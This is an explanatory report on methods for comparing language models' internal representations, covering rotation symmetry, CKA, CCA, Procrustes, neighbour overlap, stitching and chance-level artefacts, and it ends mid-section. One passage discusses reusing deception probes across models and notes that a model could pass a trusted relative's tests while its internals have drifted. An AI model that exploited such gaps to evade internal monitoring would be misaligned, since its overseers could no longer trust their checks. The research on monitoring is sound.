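# Comparing the internal representations of different language models: methods, findings and use in safety evaluation

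## What does it mean to compare the insides of two language models?

A language model predicts how a text continues, one piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, which anyone who holds the model's weights (the numerical settings that training leaves behind) can record. To compare the internal representations of two or more models, researchers record these lists for the same texts and measure how much structure they have in common. The idea is older than language models. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) applied it to image classifiers in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, drawing on a long line of neuroscience research that compares brain areas, individuals and species this way.

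In this report, "representation" means an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation, following Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). The word doesn't imply that the model understands the data.

### From a text to a table of numbers

Most current models share a design, the transformer, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out for the Llama family. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. An attention block moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. It computes an update and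 adds it:

new vector = old vector + block(normalised old vector)

The vector for one token after a given layer is its hidden state, or activation. Because each block only adds to this vector, the hidden state is the sum of the original embedding and all the updates so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

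Width is 512 in Pythia-70m, a very small research model, and 2048 in the larger Pythia-1.4B. Elhage and colleagues say it ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

To compare two models, a researcher gives both the same n texts, picks a layer in each, and keeps one vector per text. Stacking each model's vectors gives a table with n rows and d columns. The inputs are paired, so row 17 describes text 17 in both tables. This matching of rows is the only thing the two tables are sure to have in common.

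Comparing models also requires matching their layers. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared five small models with between 17 and 49 layers. Layer 10 is at a different point in each, so the paper compared the models at the same relative depths, such as a quarter of the way through and halfway.

### Why the tables do not line up

Subtracting one table from the other is often impossible because the tables have different numbers of columns. In the study by Gabriel and colleagues, the table for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B had 1536 columns, while the tables for the other four models had 2048. Even when the widths match, subtraction is not very informative. Training starts from random numbers, and no particular piece of information has to end up in a particular column, so there is no reason to expect column 7 of one model to correspond to column 7 of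 another.

A deeper obstacle is that a single model can have endlessly many different tables. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* while looking for a way to shrink models. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. It preserves all lengths and angles, and multiplying it by its transpose Qᵀ gives the identity matrix. We can edit the model as follows.

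1. Multiply the embedding table by Q, so that every starting vector x becomes xQ.
2. Replace each matrix W that takes input from the residual stream with QᵀW. The block then computes (xQ)(QᵀW) = xW, exactly the numbers it had before.
3. Multiply each block's output matrix by Q, so that its update arrives already rotated and the running total stays consistent.
4. Multiply the final matrix by Qᵀ on the left, which undoes the rotation just before the prediction.

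The normalisation between blocks must give the same result whether it is applied before or after the rotation. RMSNorm, the usual kind in recent models, meets this condition once any learned scale factors are moved into the next matrix, because it divides a vector by its length, which rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which gives special status to the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. With either kind of normalisation, the edited model gives the same outputs as the original, although the entries of its hidden states are different.

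Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, turned this into a working privacy scheme. A user multiplies the embeddings by a secret rotation and sends them to a server, which runs all the layers in the rotated coordinates. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the scheme needed a small change to the normalisation and some fine-tuning, and it raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 0.4%. Without the rotation, an attacker who matched vectors against the public embedding table had the right token among the ten best guesses over 35% of the time. With the rotation, recovery fell to at most 1.3%. A researcher who compares two models entry by entry faces much the same problem as this attacker. Yukhimchuk and colleagues also warn that the server can still see the vectors' lengths and pairwise distances, which a sensible comparison of two models can use.

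This shows that models *could* differ by a rotation, but only experiments can show whether separately trained models do. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, examined nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starts and fitted the best rotation from one copy's hidden states to another's. The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from "no rotation" was 31.99, and theory predicts 32.00 for a random rotation. McCann also trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy. This is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features. Applied directly to the other copies, it did worse in the later layers than always predicting the average vector. After a single fitted rotation, it recovered 85% to 99% of the variance.

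McCann's title overstates the case a little. Even after the rotation, the activity of individual features correlated only at about 0.25 to 0.44 between copies, so the copies differ by more than a rotation. The models were also tiny and shared one architecture and one training corpus. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some coordinates have special significance in practice, so the coordinates are not wholly arbitrary. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its steps separately for each coordinate. This does not contradict McCann, because the special coordinates can differ from copy to copy.

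The ways a model's internal vectors can be re-expressed without changing its outputs also depend on which part of the model they come from. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025), the internal units of a feed-forward block can generally only be reordered, the residual stream can be rotated, and the vectors inside an attention head can be transformed by any invertible linear map. Because rotations preserve angles and other linear maps may not, the angle between two hidden states in the residual stream is a property of the model, while the angle between two vectors inside an attention head may depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights training produced.

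### Choosing which differences to ignore

Every comparison has to treat some differences between tables as different descriptions of the same thing. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), lists the differences commonly treated this way.

| Change | Effect on the table | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | swaps columns | distances and angles between texts, and each column's contents |
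| Rotation (reflections allowed) | mixes columns without stretching | distances and angles |
| Uniform scaling | multiplies every entry by one positive number | angles and ratios of distances |
| Shift | adds one fixed vector to every row | distances |
| Any invertible linear change | mixes and stretches columns | whatever a linear formula can recover |
| Affine change | an invertible linear change plus a shift | the same, if the formula may include a constant |

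A similarity score that ignores every invertible linear change can fail to distinguish between models. Some researchers argued for such scores because the next layer could always undo the change. But Kornblith and colleagues showed that if the width is at least as large as the number of texts, and no row of either table is a linear combination of the other rows, some invertible matrix turns the first table exactly into the second, whatever the two contain. The score therefore gives every such pair of tables the same value. Widths this large occur in practice. Gabriel and colleagues, for example, used sets of 200 texts with models 1536 or 2048 wide.

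Kornblith and colleagues' second objection is that training itself is sensitive to stretching. Networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on which directions carry most of the variation, and a score that ignores stretching discards that information. They recommended ignoring only rotation and uniform scaling, and built the score CKA (centered kernel alignment) to do so.

That is a good default, though it does not suit every purpose. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the choice of which differences to ignore is part of the claim a study makes. Someone who wants to know whether two models place the same texts close together should ignore rotation and scale. Someone who only cares whether the same information can be recovered by a linear formula can also ignore stretching. A claim that two models have matching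 individual units still holds if the units are reordered, but it holds under few other changes. Two studies of the same pair of models can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct, because they test different claims.

### One vector per text

A text of 50 tokens yields 50 hidden states at each layer, but the table holds only one of them per text. The last token's hidden state is a natural choice because, in a transformer, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last one can draw on the whole text. The main alternative is the mean of the hidden states of all the tokens.

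The first token is a bad choice because its vector is computed without the rest of the text and also barely varies between texts. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied Qwen3-4B, which adds no special start token, so the first token is the first piece of the user's text. At the model's seventh layer, that token's vector suddenly grows to hundreds of times its earlier size, and from then on it points in almost the same direction whatever the text. According to Sun and colleagues, this happens because one or two early blocks write enormous values into a few entries of the vector, always in nearly fixed proportions. Later updates to those entries are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so they barely change the values until a block near the end cancels them out. When normalisation divides the vector by its huge length, every other entry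 shrinks to almost nothing, leaving a nearly constant vector. A table of first-token vectors would therefore have n almost identical rows and contain almost no information about the texts.

Gabriel and colleagues found the same effect when they tested five ways of choosing a vector. In each of their four transformers, at least one of the single-token methods produced vectors that collapsed onto a single axis. Averaging over tokens avoided this, so they used it for every model. Their fifth model, Mamba, has no attention and compresses the preceding text into a running state of fixed size. Its last-token vectors separated the categories of text better than its averages did, so using averages for every model may have understated how well Mamba matched the others. Averaging also dilutes an oversized first vector without removing it, which may not be enough in a short text.

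### Directions with a meaning

Much of the work on hidden states concerns single directions rather than whole tables. The simplest to compute is a mean-difference direction, which is the average hidden state for texts with some property minus the average for texts without it. The two groups might be harmful and harmless requests, or true and false statements.

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether a property is present. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. To change what the model does, a researcher can add a steering vector to the hidden state, at a chosen strength, while the model is running. Researchers often use mean-difference directions as steering vectors.

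A probe and a steering vector are both stored as lists of d numbers, and people routinely measure the angle between them. Yao and colleagues object that the two are different kinds of thing. Suppose hidden states have two entries, and the steering vector and the probe's weights are both (1, 1), so their cosine similarity is 1. If we re-describe every hidden state by doubling its first entry, the steering vector must become (2, 1) to have the same effect, and the probe's weights must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. Steering still raises the probe's total by 2, but the cosine similarity has dropped to 0.8. A rotation would have changed both lists in the same way and left the cosine similarity at 1. Comparing the two by angle is therefore fine as long as one accepts that stretching the space is a real change.

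### Scoring, translating and comparing directions

Researchers do three things with these materials. They compute a similarity score, a single number for how alike two tables are. They fit a map, usually a matrix, that turns one model's hidden states into estimates of the other's. They also check whether a particular direction in one model, such as a probe for deception, has a counterpart in another. This generally requires either a fitted map or two models that descend from the same parent model.

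Two models can match well by one kind of comparison and poorly by another, as Mamba shows. Gabriel and colleagues measured how often two models pick the same text as the nearest neighbour of a given text. At the final layer, the four pairs that included Mamba agreed least often of the ten pairs tested. Yet when the researchers fitted linear maps between models and tested them on texts not used in the fitting, the best map was between Mamba and SmolLM2, a transformer from Hugging Face. It picked out the matching text from 32 candidates 97% of the time. They suggest that Mamba's activations are "rotated or scaled differently". Rotation and uniform scaling cannot explain the low agreement, because neither changes which texts are nearest neighbours. Uneven stretching is the likelier explanation, because it can change the nearest neighbours and a linear map can correct it.

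Safety researchers have two practical reasons to compare models' internals. The first is to reuse tools for studying them. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that developers and users were still discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, in models years after training, and they hoped that studying the internals would offer a more systematic way to find such problems. But a probe or steering vector built for one model is usually useless in the coordinates of the next, and building a new one takes labelled examples and testing. An easily built translation between models would save much of that work. The second reason is that, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, two models may behave alike on a set of inputs while using dissimilar representations. A model could therefore pass the same tests as a trusted relative even though its internals have changed. Some proposals would score a model's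 safety by how far its internal separation of harmful from harmless requests has drifted from that relative's. Landau and Keren note that similar structure does not establish what the structure represents, which is a reason for caution about any such score. Two models might both separate harmful requests from harmless ones merely because the two groups use different vocabulary.

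## How is the similarity of two models' representations measured?

Many measures can reduce two tables with paired rows to a single similarity score. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues defines 53 measures of similarity between networks, including some that compare only outputs. Most of the common measures either try to match the columns of the two tables or compare how the two models arrange the texts.

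A small example shows how far similarity measures can disagree. Model A has a width of two and places four texts at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Model B places the same texts at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), tripling the second number. Tables X and Y hold the points from A and B, with one row per text. Every column already averages zero. With real tables, researchers usually subtract each column's average first, so that shifting all the points doesn't change the score.

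### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, searches for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v

The method then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower table has no directions left. The score is the average of the correlations between the two sums in each pair, or of the squares of those correlations.

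In the example, Y's first column equals X's, and its second is three times X's. Multiplying by three does not affect a correlation, so both canonical correlations and the score are 1. CCA ignores every affine change. It can show that two tables hold the same linearly recoverable information, but not whether that information is prominent in both. It also stops working when the width reaches the number of texts, for the reason Kornblith and colleagues proved.

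In 2017 Raghu and colleagues proposed SVCCA, a variant for neural networks, arguing that the directions with the least variance are mostly noise. SVCCA first finds each table's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the rows vary along them. It then runs CCA on only the top components, keeping enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. Y's first column accounts for 10% of Y's variance, so SVCCA keeps both directions and also gives 1. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), proposed by Morcos and colleagues in 2018, instead gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the first table, so its result can depend on which model comes first.

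Linear regression is a close relative. It fits a matrix W so that XW approximates Y, and reports the share of Y's variance recovered:

R² = 1 − min‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This score is 1 in the example too. Any invertible linear change to X leaves it unchanged, but stretching Y changes how much each part of Y counts toward it.

### Comparing pairs of texts: RSA and CKA

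Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares two models without matching their columns. It measures how similar each pair of texts is within one model, does the same in the other model, and correlates the two lists of similarities. With n texts, each list has n(n − 1)/2 entries.

The result depends heavily on which measures the researcher chooses for these steps. If the example uses ordinary distances, texts 1 and 2 are 2 apart in model A, texts 3 and 4 are also 2 apart, and the other four pairs are 1.41 apart. In model B the corresponding distances are 2, 6 and 3.16. Texts 1 and 2 are therefore tied for the furthest pair in model A but are the closest pair in model B. The rank correlation between the two lists of distances is 0, while the ordinary correlation is 0.32. Kriegeskorte and colleagues measured similarity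 within a model by correlating the entries of two vectors. Like LayerNorm, this subtracts the average of each vector's own entries, so the result of that version of RSA can change when a model's representations are rotated, whereas rotation leaves distances unchanged.

CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues designed to ignore rotation and uniform scaling, fixes these choices. It fills an n-by-n table for each model with the dot products between texts. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it. For the usual linear version, the same number comes from the columns:

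CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

For the example:

- XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √(4 + 4) = 2.83.
- YᵀY has 2 and 18, so ‖YᵀY‖ = √(4 + 324) = 18.11.
- YᵀX has 2 and 6, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 4 + 36 = 40.

CKA is therefore 40/(2.83 × 18.11), or about 0.78. Had model B merely rotated the four points, both CKA and CCA would be 1.

CKA runs from 0 to 1, and because of the centring, shifts don't affect it either. Stretching one axis does change it, but not in proportion to the stretch. If model B stretched the second axis a millionfold, making the difference between texts 1 and 2 negligible beside the others, CKA would fall only to 0.71. Statisticians already knew the linear version as the RV coefficient, which dates from 1976. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a version with an RBF kernel, which can emphasise small distances, and found similar results in most experiments.

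Each CKA value compares one layer with one other layer, so a study of whole models has to summarise many values. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, computed CKA for every pair of layers among 23 open-weight models of 1 to 72 billion parameters and summarised the results in two ways. The first method averages the values for all pairs of layers between two models. Even a model compared with itself scores below 1 by this method, because its early and late layers differ. The highest score was 0.92, for Microsoft's phi-4 compared with itself. The second method finds each layer's best match in the other model and averages those values, so identical models score 1. The least similar pair, two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, scored 0.106 by the first method and 0.288 by the second. A CKA of 0.3 between two models therefore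 means little unless we know how the researchers combined the layers.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one table to fit the other as closely as possible:

distance = min‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*), over all rotations and reflections Q

‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches space along its main directions. Researchers often centre both tables and divide each by its overall size first, so that shifts and scale don't affect the distance. The distance then ranges from 0 for identical shapes to √2, about 1.41. In the example, no rotation improves the fit, and the distance is 0.46.

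In 2021, Williams and colleagues placed this measure in a general theory of shapes. They proved that it obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from model A to model C is never more than the distances from A to B and from B to C added together. CKA is not guaranteed to obey this inequality, which matters when mapping many models.

When the widths differ, a researcher can add columns of zeros to the narrower table, as *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) does. The paper also turns the distance into a similarity score by halving it and subtracting the result from 1. It describes this score as running from 0 to 1, but the distance cannot exceed 1.41, so the score cannot fall below 0.29.

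### Neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap only concerns which texts are close together. For each text i, find its k nearest texts in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and count those that appear in both:

overlap = (1/nk) × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

Huh and colleagues used this overlap score, which they called mutual k-nearest neighbours, to argue in 2024 that models' representations are converging. A related score, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of texts that appear in at least one model's set of neighbours. If two models each have ten neighbours for a text and share five of them, the overlap is 0.5 but the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or about 0.33, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

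With k = 2, text 1 has texts 3 and 4 as neighbours in model A, but in model B text 2 is nearest and displaces one of them. Text 1 likewise displaces one of text 2's neighbours, while texts 3 and 4 keep theirs, so the overlap is 0.75. This is barely above chance, since Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated tables score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.67 here. Many studies instead find neighbours by the angle between vectors. Tripling the second axis moves texts 3 and 4 straight outwards without changing any angles, so by that measure the neighbours would stay the same.

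In a second example, every text's nearest neighbour changes between models, but CKA stays close to 1. Both models place eight texts in two groups of four, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). In model A, each group forms a rectangle 1 wide and 2 tall. In model B, each rectangle is 2 wide and 1 tall, and each text is at the same corner as in A. Each text's nearest neighbour is therefore beside it in A and above or below it in B. With k = 1, the neighbour overlap is 0, but CKA is 0.998 because the gap between the two groups accounts for almost all the variance.

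Conversely, a distortion of distances that keeps their order leaves every neighbour set intact but can lower CKA, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper treats agreement on distances as a stronger condition than agreement on neighbours, since the distances determine the neighbours. That holds for exact agreement, but as the rectangles show, nearly perfect agreement by CKA doesn't guarantee any agreement on neighbours.

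| Score | Changes it ignores | Value when B triples one axis |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (average correlation) | any affine change | 1 |
| SVCCA | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 0.78 |
| RSA (distances, rank correlation) | the same, and any change that keeps all distances in order | 0 |
| Procrustes distance (centred, size one) | rotation, uniform scaling, shift | 0.46, where 0 means identical |
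| Neighbour overlap (distances, k = 2) | the same, and any change that keeps each text's neighbours | 0.75 |

### Stitching: does the difference matter to the model?

Computing these scores does not involve running the rest of either model, so they cannot show whether a difference affects what the model does. Stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi proposed in 2015, tests this directly:

1. Run an input through the first model up to a chosen layer.
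2. Pass the hidden states through a small connector that converts them to the second model's width.
3. Feed the result into a chosen point in the second model and run its remaining layers.
4. Compare the hybrid's performance with that of the second model on its own.

Researchers train only the connector and keep both models' weights fixed. For transformers, the connector can be a single linear map applied to each token. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) stresses that the connector should have very little capacity, because a powerful one could do the task itself. Researchers can fit the connector by least squares to best reproduce the second model's hidden states, or train it so that the hybrid performs well. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) compares these two methods for image networks.

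In the worked example, a connector that triples the second number turns A's vectors exactly into B's, so the hybrid would lose no performance, although CKA is only 0.78. Two tables could also have a CKA close to 1 and produce a hybrid that performs poorly, if the later layers depend on a low-variance direction that only one of the models has. Stitching with a linear connector tolerates stretching as well as CCA does. It also avoids CCA's problem with wide tables, provided the researchers test the hybrid on texts they did not use to fit the connector.

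However, a successful stitch is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined small image networks at mismatched depths. The hybrids could reach high accuracy when the first network's layer came later than the second's, even if the two layers were far apart. They suspect that the connector produces a different representation from the one the second network normally receives, but one that happens to give similar results. If so, stitching shows that the first model has the information the second one needs, but not that the two encode it alike. Stitching also takes a lot of computation, since every pair of layers needs its own trained connector.

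### How do the scores fare when the answer is known?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, propose that a good score should give a small distance between copies of a model that differ only in their random initialization, and a large distance when a representation loses information that matters.

The first test used BERT, an early language model with 12 layers. PWCCA failed because it placed layer 7 of one copy further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did well, placing the two layer 7s closer to each other than layer 7 is to layers 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance performed better than PWCCA but worse than CKA, distinguishing layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

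For the second test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until each score showed more change than a new random start would cause. They also measured how accurately a probe could still classify a sentence's sentiment. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, with 50% being chance. PWCCA reached the threshold when about 55% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy was 75%. Procrustes reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and CKA only at 97%, with accuracy at 63%. CKA was probably the least sensitive because a few large directions dominate it, as in the rectangle example.

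Rank correlations were then used to measure how well each score's distances tracked differences in performance. The average correlation over the language tests was 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. Procrustes was the most consistent of the three, though its lead in these averages is small.

One of these tests used 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned from the same starting point with different random seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary data, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on unusual sentences designed to expose a reliance on word overlap. Distances computed only on ordinary data correlated with the differences in accuracy on the unusual sentences, at 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. So some of PWCCA's sensitivity to the random seed, which counted against it in the first test, reflected real differences in behaviour. But when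 the copies also came from different pretraining runs, no measure correlated above 0.25 with accuracy on two other sets of unusual sentences.

The broadest comparison is by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark that applies 24 measures to 14 kinds of network for text, images and graphs. Its March 2025 version includes a modern language model, SmolLM2-1.7B. There are six tests:

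- **Accuracy gap:** are less similar copies further apart in accuracy?
- **Prediction gap:** do less similar copies differ more in their individual predictions?
- **Random labels:** can the score group models by how much of their training data had scrambled labels?
- **Shortcuts:** can it group models by how reliably an artificial clue gave away the answer in training?
- **Augmentation:** can it group models by how much the researchers altered the training texts?
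- **Layer order:** does similarity fall as layers get further apart?

The results below are for BERT on movie-review sentences. The first two columns and the last show rank correlations, signed so that higher is better. In the other three, 1 means the score separates the groups perfectly.

| Score | Accuracy gap | Prediction gap | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
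| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

Nearly all of these measures put layers in order, but none usefully predicts the accuracy gap. On the shortcut test, which checks whether two models rely on different features of the text, neighbour overlap scores highest, with a mediocre 0.64. CKA scores only 0.38, although it scored a perfect 1.00 on the same test with an image network.

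Small choices in preparing the tables can matter as much as the choice of score. In the random-labels test, Procrustes rises from 0.49 to 0.86 if the researcher doesn't scale both tables to the same size.

Across all the tests and models, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, a close relative that uses distances instead of dot products. The advice is reasonable, but it is based on models fine-tuned to classify text, and all the tests except layer order use only the final hidden layer. The earlier survey, which collected the results of many such tests, likewise found that no measure stands out and that most tests had covered only a few measures.

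Two models may behave differently even when their representations are similar by several measures. In a 2025 study of image classifiers, Klabunde and colleagues examined networks trained to resist small, deliberate distortions of their inputs. On the large ImageNet dataset, more resistant networks had more similar representations by CKA, Procrustes and neighbour overlap, but their predictions on ordinary images agreed less. By CKA and Procrustes, the representations were more similar for images on which two networks' predictions differed than for those on which they matched. The differences in prediction arose in the final classification layer, after the point where the researchers had taken the representations, and retraining that layer alone brought the predictions closer together.

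## When is a high similarity score an artefact?

Two unrelated tables of random numbers can have a CKA of 0.8 when each has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns. Neither figure is unusual. CodeLlama-7B, a code-writing model from Meta, is 4,096 wide, and several of the studies below use 1,024 inputs.

### Width

CKA adds up squares, and that is the source of the trouble. Suppose X and Y hold independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of CKA depends on the covariances between X's columns and Y's columns. The true covariances are all zero, but an estimate from n texts misses zero by a random amount, whose average square is 1/(n − 1). Squaring makes every miss positive, so the misses pile up instead of cancelling. There are d_x × d_y pairs of columns, and Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected total is

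E‖C‖² = d_x d_y/(n − 1)

where C is the table of estimated covariances. With both widths at 4096 and 1,024 texts, this "interaction energy" is about 16,400.

The denominator of CKA does the same sum within each table. Each column's covariance with itself is about 1, so d columns contribute about d. The pairs of different columns, of which there are nearly d², contribute chance covariances worth about d²/n. For two tables of equal width,

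CKA ≈ (d²/n)/(d + d²/n) = (d/n)/(1 + d/n) = d/(n + d)

which is 4096/5120, or 0.8.

Gröger and colleagues describe the chance level as growing in proportion to d/n, which is a good approximation only when the width is much smaller than the number of texts. Here d/n is 4, but CKA cannot exceed 1. The approximation leaves out the chance covariances inside each table, which hold the score down. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes a formula from earlier statistical work that confirms the version including these covariances. For equal widths, the formula reduces to d/(n + d + 1), which also gives 0.80.

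The CKA of 0.8 comes from the dot product of each text with itself. In each random table, this is about 4096, while the dot product of two different texts is typically about 64 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The 1,024 large entries lie on the diagonal of the n-by-n table of dot products and make up 80% of its sum of squares. Both models have these entries in the same places, so the score reflects only each text's similarity to itself.

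Width also inflates the scores of models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues consider two models that share part of their variance. If they share half, their CKA over an unlimited supply of texts would be 0.25. The calculation above, extended to this case, would give about (0.25 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 0.85 for 1,024 texts at a width of 4096. Scores would then range only from about 0.8 for unrelated models to 1 for identical ones.

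Real hidden states do not spread their variance evenly over all their directions, which lowers the chance level. A common measure of the spread is the participation ratio, or effective dimension:

γ = (Σλ)²/Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. It equals d if all directions vary equally and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. For normally distributed data with the same γ in both models, the chance level is about γ/(n + γ).

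| Texts | Chance CKA, γ = 4096 | Chance CKA, γ = 100 | Chance neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.050 |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

A 4096-wide language model with a few dominant directions may therefore have a chance CKA far below 0.8, and its width alone is not enough to calculate the right figure. Width still matters in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of image models within two families, always on the same 1,024 images, and found that the score needed to beat chance rose with the pair's combined width (a correlation of 0.88).

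The last column of the table is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. RSA is a correlation, so it also stays near zero for unrelated tables. Procrustes similarity and PWCCA rise with width.

### Depth

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. The best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If model A has L_A layers and model B has L_B, there are M = L_A × L_B pairs, and Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated models

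expected best score ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ bounds its random spread and C is a constant. This is an upper limit, and it grows slowly. For independent, normally distributed scores, the best of 4 pairs (two layers each) is on average about 1σ above the mean, and the best of 16,384 pairs (128 layers each) is about 3.9σ above it.

How much this matters depends on σ. With 1,024 texts and k = 10, neighbour overlap has a σ of about 0.001, if the texts' overlaps vary independently. The best of 1,024 independent layer pairs would then score about 0.013 instead of 0.010. Real models have fewer independent pairs, because neighbouring layers resemble each other. On these numbers, depth is a much smaller problem than width, which can invalidate a comparison. Depth matters more when there are few texts, because σ is larger, and when layers differ in effective dimension,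 because the best-scoring pair then tends to be the one with the highest chance level.

### Debiased CKA

If the diagonal causes the inflation, the obvious remedy is to remove it. Debiased CKA does this in four steps:

1. Compute the n-by-n tables of dot products for the two models, K and L.
2. Set the diagonal of each to zero.
3. Compute H(K, L) = [ΣKL + (ΣK × ΣL)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) × Σ(row total of K × row total of L)] / (n(n − 3)). Here ΣKL adds up the products of matching entries, ΣK and ΣL add up all the entries of each table, and the last sum runs over the texts.
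4. Divide H(K, L) by √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)).

The second and third terms in step 3 do the centring without adding the diagonal back in. Unrelated tables now score about zero on average, though a single score can be slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues tested this by comparing a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. By the formula they quote, uncorrected CKA should rise from about 0.07 to about 0.71 over that range. Debiased CKA stayed at zero throughout. They then compared two image networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the brain data, so that pictures and recordings no longer matched, barely changed uncorrected CKA, and made no difference for one type of recording, magnetoencephalography (MEG). Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data and slightly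 positive for the correctly matched fMRI scans. It showed no similarity for MEG even when the data were correctly matched, so the similarity in the uncorrected score had been an artefact.

Debiasing assumes that the recorded columns are the whole representation. Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain region's neurons, and *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that debiased CKA is then too low. If Q neurons are recorded from each of two regions with effective dimension γ, debiased CKA is about the true value divided by 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. One of the paper's simulations uses two identical representations with γ = 300 and Q = 200, for which the formula gives 0.40 instead of 1. Recording a language model's full hidden state avoids this problem, but keeping only a sample of its entries to save memory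 reintroduces it.

### Calibration by shuffling

Debiasing is specific to CKA. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any similarity score, because it measures the chance level directly:

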